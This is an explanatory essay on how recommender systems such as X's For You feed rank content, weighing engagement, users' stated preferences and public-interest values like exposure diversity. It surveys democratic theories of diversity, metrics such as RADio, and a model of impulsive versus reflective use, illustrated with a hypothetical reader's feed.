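# User-centred design of recommender systems and public-interest values

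## Recommender systems, user preferences and public-interest values

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user. Recommenders pick the posts in a social media feed, the next video, the songs in a playlist and the products on a shop's front page. Unlike a search engine, a recommender needs no query. This matters particularly for news, because people cannot search for an event they have not heard of. Amazon ran the first widely known online recommender in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies made recommendation central to their products only in the 2010s, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

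Most large recommenders order items mainly by how likely the user is to click, watch, like or share them. Researchers and some companies, unhappy with the results, have proposed involving users in the design by asking them what they want, giving them settings to change, or letting them help decide what the system should aim for. This might well produce feeds that users like better. It is much less obvious that it would also serve public-interest values such as exposure diversity (the variety of topics, sources or viewpoints a user is shown), because a person can be content with a narrow feed.

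### How a feed comes together

Most commercial recommenders gather a pool of candidate items, score each one, and then adjust the resulting list (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*). The For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because the company has published much of the code, first in March 2023 and several times since. The August 2026 release included the core ranking code and the filters (Pensler, *Auf GitHub*, ComputerBase).

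Suppose a reader called Nora opens the feed on a Monday. A local newspaper she does not follow has just posted a long report on the city council's plan to close two bus routes, and the council votes on Thursday.

A platform can rank a news report only if it has first gathered it as a candidate for the user's feed. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that X released in 2025 and found that it gathers some 1,700 posts when a user opens the feed. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the software finds the rest through models of the user's interests and past interactions. Because no platform can score billions of posts while someone waits, a fast, rough method discards nearly all of them and leaves the careful ordering for later. This first selection matters a good deal for variety, since no later adjustment can bring back a newspaper's posts if they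 were never gathered.

Next the software scores each candidate. A machine-learning model estimates, from what Nora and people with similar records did with similar posts, the chance that she will react to this one in various ways. X (2026) lists fifteen such reactions in the notes to its May release, from liking and replying to lingering on a post, blocking its author and reporting it. The score is a weighted sum:

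score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight X gives that reaction. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights.

Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the probabilities and the weights are different in kind. The probabilities are forecasts, which engineers can check against what users go on to do, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5. In a hypothetical example, out of a thousand readers like Nora, 4 would like the bus report and 3 would reply to it, while 30 would like a joke about the mayor and 1 would reply. Counting only those two reactions, the report scores 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 13.5 = 42.5 per thousand readers under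 the old reply weight, and the joke scores 28.5. With the reply weight at 5 and the like weight unchanged, the report scores 17 and the joke 20, so the joke ranks higher even though the readers' reactions are the same.

The last stage adjusts the list as a whole. X's 2026 model deliberately scores each post independently of the others in the pool, so the highest-scoring posts may well come from two or three prolific authors. To add variety, X lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, a kind of adjustment engineers call re-ranking. Separate filters remove posts that are too old, unsafe or already familiar to the user, and a final step inserts advertisements.

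Some adjustments work against variety. The code that Bekavac and Mayer audited also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by a default factor of 0.75, so the bus report would lose a quarter of its score because Nora does not follow the account that posted it. X may use a different value in the live feed. The audit found thirteen places where the public code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X left out of the release, and the parts that rank and filter posts were among the hardest to inspect. Although the published code is good evidence of how the feed works, it gives little indication of how strongly each part affects the results.

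### Why engagement became the usual target

Clicks, viewing time, likes, replies and shares are collectively called engagement. Stray, Halevy and colleagues define engagement as users' behaviour in the normal course of using a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. The correlation is an assumption, and companies have revised it. YouTube optimised for clicks until 2012, then moved to watch time after lurid thumbnails had spread across the site.

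The main attraction of engagement data is its volume. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay gives the example of someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years. If the videos average 20 seconds and the user skips half of them, the company records that person's reactions to more than half a million videos. Surveys produce far less data, since platforms question only a very small fraction of their users, and paid raters cost money for every label. Behavioural records cost almost nothing extra because people generate them by using the product.

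Platforms funded by advertising also have a financial reason to optimise for engagement, because they earn money from users' attention. Cooper and Arnao argue in the online publication ProMarket that weak competition has let dominant social media firms maximise engagement without concern for users' experience. The link between engagement and revenue is weaker for other operators. Subscription services have to keep customers over long periods, which current recommenders are bad at optimising for, and some operators, including news publishers, may not use recommenders to make money at all. These operators optimise for engagement mostly because it is convenient.

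### What a reader does, what she says and what serves the public

Ranking by engagement assumes that what people do reveals what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that this is a mistaken foundation for online platforms, pointing to the many users who seem to regret the time they spend there.

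A stated preference is what a user says they want when asked. Facebook has asked people whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks viewers to rate earlier recommendations. Elicitation is any procedure that gets users to state their preferences or values.

A public-interest value is a goal justified by its benefit to society, whether or not each user asks for it. Examples include accuracy, an informed public and exposure diversity, the last of which comes up most often in debates about news. Such a goal may concern users as a population rather than as individuals. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (2023) takes its values from the principles of public service media and proposes a measure of how far recommendations familiarise a whole population of users with chosen categories of content. A recommender could do badly on such a measure even if it satisfied every user.

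The bus report would rank differently depending on whether the feed followed Nora's revealed preferences, her stated preferences or the public interest. She has scrolled past every story about the council for a year, so her revealed preferences put the report near the bottom. When asked, she says she would like a little local politics, perhaps one story a day, which would put it somewhere in the middle. From the city's point of view, it belongs at the top until Thursday, because residents can only object to a plan they know about.

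Asking Nora what she wants serves the public interest only because of the answer she happened to give. If she had said that council news bores her and she wants none of it, her words would have matched her behaviour, and both would have gone against the public interest. A designer who understood her perfectly would still have had to decide whether to show her the report.

These positions are also harder to determine than they look in the example. Nora may have scrolled past because the headlines were dull, and she may have asked for a little local politics because she thinks that is what a good citizen ought to say. Somebody has to argue for "the city's point of view", because it is not a measurement.

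### Designing with users, and designing for everyone affected

User-centred design practices differ in how much power they give users. Some give them little, because designers study users through interviews, surveys and observation but make the decisions themselves. User controls give them more. These are settings or instructions that let users change their recommendations directly, for example by asking for more local news or muting the word "council". Users can then shape their own feeds, but only by choosing among options that someone else drew up.

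The most participatory approaches let users share in decisions about the system itself. Ekstrand et al. (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, place design projects on a spectrum of participation according to how much power participants have to shape the outcome. In co-design, as they describe it, the people a recommender affects have real authority over decisions such as where recommendations appear and who may opt out of them.

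Large companies have rarely gone that far. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) reviewed cases in which companies changed their recommenders to serve some value, and concluded that users and other affected people had seldom taken part. Its main counterexample is a small service that matches surplus food with volunteer drivers and recipient organisations. Donors, drivers, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of their own priorities, including how to trade efficiency against equity. The system used these models to rank options on the participants' behalf, then combined the rankings under a Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher each model ranks it. The project's designers reported a better distribution of food, and participants thought the new system fairer. The result is encouraging, but a feed with hundreds of millions of users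 cannot bring all its interested parties into a few workshops, as a food service can.

Value-sensitive design starts from the values of everyone a design affects, including people who don't use it. For example, when a navigation app sends drivers down a quiet street, the residents live with traffic caused by recommendations made to other people.

*Project HERMES*, by the Slovak research institute KInIT, applied this approach to a recommender. The team grouped people by how strongly the system affected their values and how much influence they had over its design, and gave priority to those who were strongly affected but had little influence. Participants then rated 31 values. Business participants stressed organisational goals and efficiency. Developers tended to favour values they could implement in software, such as accuracy and transparency, while people outside the business cared more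 about well-being and effects on society.

User-centred design and value-sensitive design share many methods, and one project can easily use both. They differ when what users want conflicts with what other people need. User-centred design, taken strictly, gives designers no reason to show users stories they have turned down. Value-sensitive design can supply a reason, but designers then have to decide whose values take priority, and even a carefully compiled list of values does not settle that question.

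### Why involving users might still serve public values

Involving users might help even though their wishes can diverge from public values in this way. There are three main reasons to think so. All are hypotheses about how people behave, and any of them could be false.

One argument is that people may, on reflection, want more variety than their clicks suggest. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues draw on political philosophy and bioethics to argue that informed, deliberate judgements are better than immediate ones, and they note that many people report watching more television than they afterwards endorse. They suggest showing users a summary of their past month's recommendations and asking how well it matches their goals. Nora might ask for local news if she saw that her month had contained none. But better judgement doesn't necessarily favour variety, and someone who thinks hard about her feed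 could just as well conclude that she wants fewer arguments with strangers and more gardening.

User controls may help people explore. The recommenders with the most troubling side effects tend to have passive interfaces, such as endless scrolling and autoplay, and many of the problems ease when users express their intent more clearly, as they do with a search engine. With a working control, a reader could look for unfamiliar sources without waiting for a model to detect the interest. Controls would not encourage exploration if few people used them, or if those who did mostly used them to block content. They could also make the feed more varied without increasing consumption diversity, the variety of what people read or watch.

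The remaining reason is about people as citizens. At present, product teams usually choose which public values a feed should promote and how to measure them. Stray, Halevy and colleagues argue that even when two measures track the desired outcome equally well, people may accept one and reject the other because of how it was developed. Panels of users or citizens' assemblies could make the choice more legitimate. Asked as a citizen, Nora may well say that everyone in the city should hear about the vote, even though she would skip the story herself. This argument seems the most robust because it does not depend on her tastes changing. It also gives the least assurance of a diverse feed, because an assembly can legitimately decide that diversity matters less than something else.

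One objection to user-centred design is that users may ask for less variety, and there is already some evidence of this. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter's ranking, found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked for them. Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences instead reduced anger, partisanship and hostility towards the opposing political side, but it might also reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold.

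## Choosing public-interest values and making them measurable

If an editor asks for a more diverse feed, an engineer will probably use intra-list distance, which *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (Vrijenhoek, 2026) describes as the closest thing recommender research has to a standard measure of diversity. The engineer chooses a way to score how different two items are, then averages the scores for every pair in the list. The method suits films, songs and job candidates as well as news, because it leaves open what counts as different and how much difference is enough.

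Those are the questions that matter for news. Suppose Nora's feed contains the bus report, a football result, a recipe, a celebrity divorce and the weather forecast. A measure of topic diversity would score this list very highly. It would give a low score to five articles about the bus closures written by a councillor, a driver, a shopkeeper, a cyclist and an economist, although they would tell her far more about what the council is deciding on Thursday.

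Even the term "exposure diversity" is unsettled. Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018) point out in *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* that media policy debates have used it to mean the diversity of the content audiences select, which is closer to consumption diversity than to the diversity of what a feed shows them.

### What different theories of democracy ask of a feed

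Helberger and colleagues argue that diversity is a means to an end, so designers must first decide what that end is. People value variety for many reasons, including personal fulfilment and cultural taste, but worries about narrow feeds are mostly about democracy. Theories of democracy disagree about what citizens need, and the article sets out three perspectives.

On the individual autonomy view, people know their own interests, and variety is good because it gives them more to choose from. A feed that hides things users would have liked is therefore a kind of market failure. The platform should show users the options they are missing and let them change the settings and decide how much variety they want. Suggested measures include satisfaction, awareness of options, use of the settings, session length and likes. Because session length and likes measure engagement, a platform could adopt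 this view and change little.

The deliberative view draws on Jürgen Habermas's idea of a public sphere in which citizens form opinions by exchanging reasons. A recommender built on it would show the same reader the arguments for and against the bus closures. Its designers might measure how often users engage with opposing political views, or how often people refer to the other side's arguments.

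Adversarial theorists such as Chantal Mouffe argue that the search for consensus favours whoever already dominates the debate. They want the feed to promote views that the mainstream ignores, including angry and uncomfortable ones, which would require designers to give up neutrality. The feed would succeed if it made minority voices more visible and, eventually, increased political participation.

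Helberger and colleagues found plenty of support for individual choice in existing recommenders, a few research prototypes with deliberative aims, and almost nothing adversarial. The closest commercial practice was recommending from the "long tail" of unpopular items. This helps only if those items express minority views, and some may simply be unpopular, such as a report on a flower show.

They do not choose between the three, but suggest that markets will supply the first and perhaps some of the second, leaving public-service and alternative media to provide adversarial diversity. This division of labour is practical but has an obvious weakness. People now find their news mainly through social media, according to the 2025 Reuters Digital News Report, so the neglected voices would be missing from where most people look. Another objection is that steering people towards variety is paternalistic,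 though this applies least to the autonomy view.

*Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) uses four models from a later article by Helberger. Three of them, the liberal, deliberative and critical models, largely match the perspectives above. In the fourth, the participatory model, citizens have a duty to take part in public life and should not ignore politics. Users of a participatory recommender would see the same topics, though not always the same articles. Nora might get a simple explainer about the bus plan while a transport engineer gets the full budget, and both would see the main opinions roughly in proportion to how much support each has.

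The models can require incompatible feeds, so an editor who asks for "viewpoint diversity" has not yet specified which one to build. Imagine that 90% of the published opinions on the closures are against them and 10% in favour. A participatory feed would keep the 90/10 split, a deliberative feed would move to 50/50, and a critical feed would reverse it to 10/90. A liberal feed has no target split and would mostly show Nora gardening content, although even a liberal recommender should tell people about prominent issues at key moments such as elections.

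### Five metrics

To make the choice usable by engineers, Vrijenhoek and colleagues propose five metrics.

**Calibration** compares the feed with what the user has read before:

Calibration = Σ r(c) log [r(c) / q(c)]

r(c) is the share of category c in the user's reading history, and q(c) is its share in the recommendations, adjusted slightly so that it is never zero. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A score of 0 means the feed matches the history exactly. Designers can calculate it for topics and separately for style or difficulty. Nora has never opened a council story, so a perfectly calibrated feed would contain none.

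**Fragmentation** compares users with each other. Software first groups articles about the same event into story chains, so that two people who read different reports of the council meeting count as having seen the same story. For each pair of users, the metric is 1 minus their rank-biased overlap:

Overlap = (1 − s) Σ sᵈ⁻¹A(d)

A(d) is the proportion of stories that the two users share in their top d places, and s, a number between 0 and 1, controls how quickly lower places lose importance. The average over all pairs is 0 if everyone gets the same stories in the same order and 1 if no two users share any stories.

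**Activation** measures emotional intensity. A sentiment tool rates each article from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and the metric ignores the sign, so negative and positive emotion count equally. The score is the average intensity of the feed minus that of all available articles, divided by two. A positive score means that the recommender favours emotional articles. The metric rests on the assumption that emotional articles move readers to act, which is shaky because anger makes some people withdraw.

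**Representation** applies the Calibration formula to opinions, comparing their distribution in the feed with a target distribution. The target depends on the theory of democracy. For a participatory feed, it is the distribution of opinions in the available articles. For a deliberative feed, every opinion has an equal share, and for a critical feed, the distribution in the available articles is inverted.

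**Alternative Voices** looks at who speaks or appears in the feed, whatever their opinion, and counts a hostile mention as much as an interview. It divides the share of available minority mentions that reach the feed by the same share for the majority. If the available articles mention 100 minority and 900 majority people, and the feed mentions 2 of the minority and 9 of the majority people, the score is (2/100) ÷ (9/900) = 2, so minority people are twice as likely to appear as majority people. The paper's prose describes scores above 1 the wrong way round.

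The table shows what each model would aim for. A dash means that the model sets no target.

| Model | Match with past topics | Stories shared between users | Emotional content | Balance of opinions | Minority voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Close | Few | – | – | – |
| Participatory | Looser | Many | Moderate | Proportional | Some |
| Deliberative | – | Many | Low | Equal | – |
| Critical | – | – | High | Inverted | Prominent |

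Vrijenhoek and colleagues present these as a starting point for discussion inside a media company, which seems the right way to treat them. The participatory target, for example, is supposed to reflect opinion in society, but its formula uses opinion in the available articles. The two match only if journalists have covered society fairly.

### RADio and the importance of position

The five metrics have different scales, which makes them hard to explain to an editor, and only Fragmentation accounts for the order of the list. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt all five as one kind of measurement. Each compares how something is distributed in the feed (Q) with how it is distributed in a chosen context (P). The context is the user's reading history for Calibration, another user's feed for Fragmentation, and the available articles for the other three.

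RADio measures the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler version, it gives the same answer whichever distribution comes first, and it always lies between 0 and 1 when the logarithms are in base 2. One way to write it is:

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

M is the average of P and Q, and H(X) = −Σ X(x) log₂ X(x) is the entropy of a distribution X, a measure of how evenly it is spread.

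Suppose the available articles on the bus plan are split 50/50 between supporters and opponents, while the articles in Nora's feed are split 80/20.

1. The average of the two distributions is M = (0.65, 0.35).
2. The entropy of M is −0.65 log₂ 0.65 − 0.35 log₂ 0.35 ≈ 0.934 bits.
3. The entropy of the available articles is exactly 1 bit, the maximum for two categories.
4. The entropy of the feed is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.722 bits.
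5. The divergence is 0.934 − 0.500 − 0.361 ≈ 0.073 bits.

RADio reports the square root, which behaves like a proper distance, so this feed would score about 0.27.

So far the calculation ignores position. People are much less likely to see items further down a list, and RADio therefore gives each article a weight of 1 divided by its rank. The weighted share of a viewpoint x is:

Q\*(x) = (sum of the weights of articles expressing x) / (sum of all weights)

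The final measure is the same divergence with Q\* in place of Q. When the context is ordered, as a reading history is by date, a weighted P\* also replaces P.

If Nora's feed has ten articles on the bus plan, eight for and two against, the unweighted divergence is 0.073 bits wherever the two opposing articles appear. The weighted divergence is about 0.177 bits if they are in ninth and tenth place, where they get 7% of the total weight. It is almost zero if they are in first and second place, where they get 51%. Even when five articles from each side alternate, the side that goes first gets 61% of the weight.

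These results depend on the assumption that the tenth article gets a tenth as much attention as the first. RADio also considers a gentler discount, under which the bottom two articles would count for 13%. A platform could choose between the two discounts by looking at how far its users scroll.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested the metrics on MIND, a Microsoft dataset of a million MSN News users from autumn 2019. They compared four recommenders trained to predict clicks with a list of the most popular articles and a random selection. The trained recommenders followed users' reading histories more closely than the random selection did. The researchers suggest that the trained recommenders would suit a participatory broadcaster, partly because of their low Fragmentation. But their Fragmentation scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 means no overlap, so they were low only compared with the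 random selection's 0.94.

The result for representation was stranger. A random selection should resemble the available articles fairly well, but it scored 0.26, about twice as far from them as the trained recommenders' lists. Any short list will differ from its source by chance, but that doesn't explain why lists chosen to attract clicks came closer. The measurements behind this metric were crude, and the paper found clear patterns only where the underlying data were simple, such as topic labels.

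### How public-service media choose

Public broadcasters and libraries have a public mission and less need to maximise clicks, so their task might seem easier. For *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve people at a Dutch public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, all of which were building recommenders or considering it. They also gave each participant fifteen items from the organisation's field and asked them to choose a diverse set of five while thinking aloud.

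Participants did not share a common definition. They considered topics, places, language, difficulty, the people who made an item and the people in it. Most chose items that differed from each other, but some preferred single items containing several perspectives, such as a political programme with guests from all the major parties. Others wanted to move users beyond their habits, or to correct an imbalance in the world. At the library, one participant was concerned that white American men had written so much of the catalogue. Library staff also disagreed about whether it was fine for people to read only comics and manga.

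The news organisation relied mainly on its editors. Journalists chose the app's front page, which was the same for every user, and editors could switch the recommenders off. Staff saw diversity as something to build into reporting, from the choice of stories to the choice of reporters, so that the recommender would have good material to recommend.

The broadcaster wanted viewers to recognise themselves in its programmes and also to encounter people unlike themselves, two aims that conflict. Its recommender balanced personal relevance against a "public value score", which came from a daily survey in which viewers reported whether programmes they had recently watched included, for example, particular population groups or several perspectives. This form of user involvement is unusual because viewers judge what a programme contributes, whatever their own tastes. A viewer who disliked a documentary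 could still give it a high mark for perspective. The score still depends on who answers and which questions the broadcaster asks.

The BBC has also found it hard to turn editorial norms into metrics. Vrijenhoek and colleagues cite its 2021 account of building public-service recommenders as one of several cases in which media organisations acknowledged this difficulty.

Commonality, the proposed measure of how familiar a whole population is with chosen content, can be low even when Fragmentation is low. If everyone in Nora's city saw the same ten football stories, Fragmentation would be zero, but so would commonality for local politics. Somebody has to choose the categories, and a poor choice would make the whole population familiar with the wrong things.

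### Whose definition counts

Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of democratic model to the media company, guided by its mission and its editors. This protects editorial independence, but it also lets the company choose the standard by which it is evaluated. The group making such choices can be narrow. In the Dutch interviews, nine of the twelve participants were men and eleven were white, which the researchers considered typical of the people who work on recommenders in the Netherlands. They concluded that they could use the interviews to describe current practice but not to establish what diversity should mean.

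In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) studied the gap between the people who build recommenders and the people who use them on Chinese platforms that sell local services such as meals, travel and entertainment. After reviewing earlier research and holding two focus groups, one with expert researchers and one with frequent users, they chose five values: recommendation quality, privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness. They then interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners about all five.

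Practitioners and users often used the same words for different things. For instance, they started from different ideas of fairness, and users thought practitioners' efforts on privacy and trustworthiness fell short. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreements partly to unequal power and partly to different objectives, needs and expectations. A company could therefore meet its own standard for a value and still disappoint its users.

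This evidence applies only indirectly to news. People choosing a restaurant have different concerns from people following a council vote. Diversity appears in the study only as part of recommendation quality, a way to serve users' broad interests, and none of the five values is about an informed public. Including users in the discussion would probably improve a company's idea of fairness or privacy, but it wouldn't by itself lead the company to consider the interests of the whole city.

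Vrijenhoek ran four workshops at the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, where editorial, technical, business and strategy staff, but no readers, designed metrics for the paper's own recommenders. The staff wanted a good mix of topics, some surprises and serious news near the top of the page. They were not interested in giving political parties equal attention, and one participant said that doing so was not the paper's job. Vrijenhoek concludes that a recommender can reflect a newsroom's values without necessarily benefiting society.

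### The data that researchers have

Once an organisation has chosen a value, it needs data to measure that value, and outside researchers rarely have such data. Vrijenhoek's thesis includes a review of research on news recommendation from 2022 to 2024. Of the 171 technical papers that built and tested a recommender, 98 used the public dataset MIND. The other popular public datasets came from news sites in Norway, Brazil and Denmark.

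All four datasets record clicks, and none labels the viewpoints in an article. MIND puts all political news in a single category, so a recommender trained on it could not learn from the labels to balance Democrats and Republicans. Researchers could try to extract viewpoints from the articles, but only the Danish dataset contains their full text. MIND supplied web links instead, which no longer worked by May 2025. Only 30% of MIND's articles are news, and nearly half of those are in a category for US news.

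Long-term effects are even harder to study. MIND covers six weeks and gives users new identifiers after 24 hours. None of the datasets covers a significant election, and Ekstra Bladet chose a quiet period to avoid unusual behaviour. Researchers therefore have almost no data for studying whether a feed makes people better informed before a vote.

Competitions reinforce the bias towards clicks. Ekstra Bladet's 2024 competition was also meant to address the normative side of recommendation, but the organisers chose the winner by how well a system ranked clicked articles above unclicked ones. The best entries were about equally accurate, but news made up 42% of one entry's recommendations and 4% of another's.

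Vrijenhoek suggests that because public-service media have varied content and a duty to inform, they should publish better datasets. No single dataset would be enough, since the relevant viewpoints and groups differ between countries and change over time.

### Checking whether a metric has drifted

A metric can stop matching the value it was meant to measure even if its formula stays the same. The simplest check is to show the people who chose the value which articles score high and low. At Ekstra Bladet, participants had defined newsworthiness as the share of hard news, such as politics, business and war, but they rejected the metric when they saw it in operation. They wondered where weather and crime belonged, and decided that newsworthiness depended on what was happening at the time. For example, drones were a niche subject until some appeared over Copenhagen, after which any story about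 them was breaking news.

Editors can also label a sample of articles by hand and compare their labels with the software's. RADio's pipeline counted a person as a minority voice if the software recognised the name but found no matching Wikipedia page, a method its designers called greatly oversimplified. This method would count an obscure businessman from the majority population and miss a famous politician from a minority. The designers had no hand-labelled data to measure such errors.

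Another useful check is to invent a feed that plainly violates the value and see how it scores. RADio's version of Alternative Voices fails this check. Under the critical model, a high divergence from the available articles is supposed to be good, but the measure doesn't distinguish between raising the share of minority voices and lowering it. If 20% of the people in the available articles belong to minorities, a feed that raises their share to 50% scores about 0.27, while a feed that removes them completely scores about 0.33, which counts as better. The older ratio does not have this flaw, since it falls to zero when minority voices are removed.

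It also helps to record the raw shares alongside the divergence. If every local paper stopped quoting opponents of the bus closures, a feed without any opponents would match the available articles perfectly. Under the participatory model, its Representation score would be 0, the best possible value, even though the public debate had become one-sided.

Finally, organisations should repeat the checks when the news is unusual. During the 2022 Danish election, Ekstra Bladet readers who received personalised recommendations consumed more soft news than those who saw the editors' front page. The effect was small, but tests run only in quiet weeks would not have detected it. Someone also needs to carry out these checks and keep the definitions current. When Vrijenhoek asked who at Ekstra Bladet would maintain a list of newsworthy and niche topics, the participants said nobody would. They suggested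 trying AI instead, although they had also asked for metrics they could fully understand.

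## Judging what clicks and viewing time show about users' wishes

Nora may finally open the bus report because she is worried about the closures. Or she may doubt the headline and want to check it, be angry with the author and want to tell him so, or tap on it out of habit while waiting for the kettle. It might also be the only local story on her screen. X's software logs the same click in each case, and a model trained on such clicks will probably predict that she wants more council news.

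### The case for behavioural data

Designers still have good reasons to start with behavioural data. It covers every item users see, requires no effort from them and is good at predicting what they will do next. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) argue that the field relies on it too heavily, but they accept that it works better than explicit ratings in many commercial applications. They cite the engineer Xavier Amatriain, who said, based on his experience at Netflix, that this is "almost always" true.

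Behaviour can also correct what people say about themselves. People often give flattering answers in surveys, and they forget some of their interests. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared the interests that users of a news app had selected with the articles they opened over six months. The two matched better than chance, but users had selected only some of the categories they opened most. Nora would probably never list celebrity divorces as an interest. If she reads about them every week and is glad she did, a feed based only on her stated interests would serve her worse.

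Ekstrand and Willemsen offer two explanations for why someone might say one thing and do another. The person may not understand their own wishes, in which case behaviour is the better guide. Or they may be unhappy with what they do and want to change it, in which case a recommender that learns from behaviour will reinforce the habit. The logs can look identical in both cases. Neil Hunt of Netflix acknowledged in a 2014 talk that the company's main metric, whether people watched, could not distinguish a user who valued the service from one who was addicted to it.

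### What was on the screen

Whether people click on an item depends on its position and on what surrounds it. Nora has scrolled past every council story for a year, but that is weak evidence of what she wants if the feed showed her only three, all near the bottom.

Clicks may also have little to do with the recommender. Users of the app that Park studied could reach articles through headlines, category tabs, notifications and search as well as recommendations. Where the logs contained a recommendation list for the day, only 11.3% of clicks went to an article on that list, compared with 9.1% expected by chance. An engineer who treated every click as a response to the recommendations would therefore be wrong about most of them. The logs also recorded only that a user had opened an article, not how much of it they read.

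Engagement counts are hard to interpret without knowing how much people saw. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment in which researchers showed participants less content from sources that shared their politics. Participants engaged less with those sources in total, but they engaged with a larger share of the posts they saw from them. Suppose Nora sees 100 such posts and clicks on 10, and later sees 50 and clicks on 8. Her clicks have fallen by a fifth, but her click rate has risen from 10% to 16%. Designers could disagree about whether she is losing interest or wants more.

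The same problem affects comparisons between the variety of articles users are shown and the variety they open. A user who sees 200 articles and opens five will seem to have narrow tastes partly because five articles cannot cover many categories. Park therefore repeatedly drew random samples from each user's recommendations, each containing as many articles as the user had opened. This shrank the apparent gap in variety, but among the 251 users with enough data, clicks were still somewhat more concentrated in a few categories than recommendations were.

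Over time, ranking also changes what there is to click on. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post learn from ranked feeds what spreads, and that this gradually changes the information available to everyone. If the local newspaper finds that its council reports reach nobody, it may write fewer of them or give them angrier headlines. When Nora clicks later, she would then be choosing among articles that earlier rankings had helped to shape.

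### A model of impulsive and reflective use

Even with a good selection on the screen, people may choose things they wouldn't want on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl elsewhere. Their model assumes a platform run only to make users happy, so the harm it describes does not depend on advertising or greed.

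In the model, the platform shows a stream of items to a user who has two selves. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q, called the span. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability p, an item appeals to it so strongly that the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The researchers call p the moreishness of the content. The reflective self can end the session only when an item lacks this appeal.

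A session therefore has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The user then continues for another p/(1 − p) items on average, gaining nothing and losing W each time. Adding the phases together gives:

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if it expects welfare to be negative.

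Suppose W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, so Nora wants to see five items on average. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Average items viewed | Nora's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.9, her sessions become almost three times as long and her welfare falls by 90%. Once p passes about 0.91, she deletes the app. A platform that measured only session length would record steady improvement until she suddenly left, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

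Long sessions can also be good for users. If p were 0 and q were 13/14, Nora's welfare would be 28 instead of 1 because she would want to see every item she viewed. The platform would record the same average session length, 14 items, in both cases.

Engagement can rise while welfare falls, even when impulse plays no part. Suppose the platform replaces one clear video about the bus plan with a long series that explains it in fragments, so Nora takes longer to find out what she came for. If v drops to 1.5 and q rises to 0.9, with p still at 0, she views 10 items instead of 5 and her welfare falls from 10 to 5.

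Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best possible welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. A language course might nearly meet both conditions, but a feed that mixes council reports, jokes and quarrels almost certainly doesn't. Removing everything moreish would also be wrong, since a gripping article can be worth reading, and in one version of the model welfare rises and then falls as moreishness increases.

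Offering users more choice may not help. In an extension of the model, the user picks the next item from a menu, and any option can trigger the impulsive self. If each option has a 20% chance of doing so, a menu of five has a 67% chance. But a longer menu is also more likely to include an option worth choosing on reflection, so the best length depends on the content.

The model is theoretical, and its parameters are not measurements of any real platform. It leaves out how habits form over time and assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the user's real ones. It also covers only the user's own welfare, not the public interest.

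### Evidence on impulse and inattention

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues tested whether impulse and reflection lead to different recommendations. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. Most then received a recommendation from one of the models, while a control group received a random article.

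The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Of those who received the "actual" recommendation, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% for the "ideal" one. Everyone then had to read their recommended article. People enjoyed the "actual" articles more (4.0 out of 7, against 3.5), but those who read the "ideal" articles felt better off (3.9 against 3.2), thought their time was better spent and were willing to pay about a fifth more for the service.

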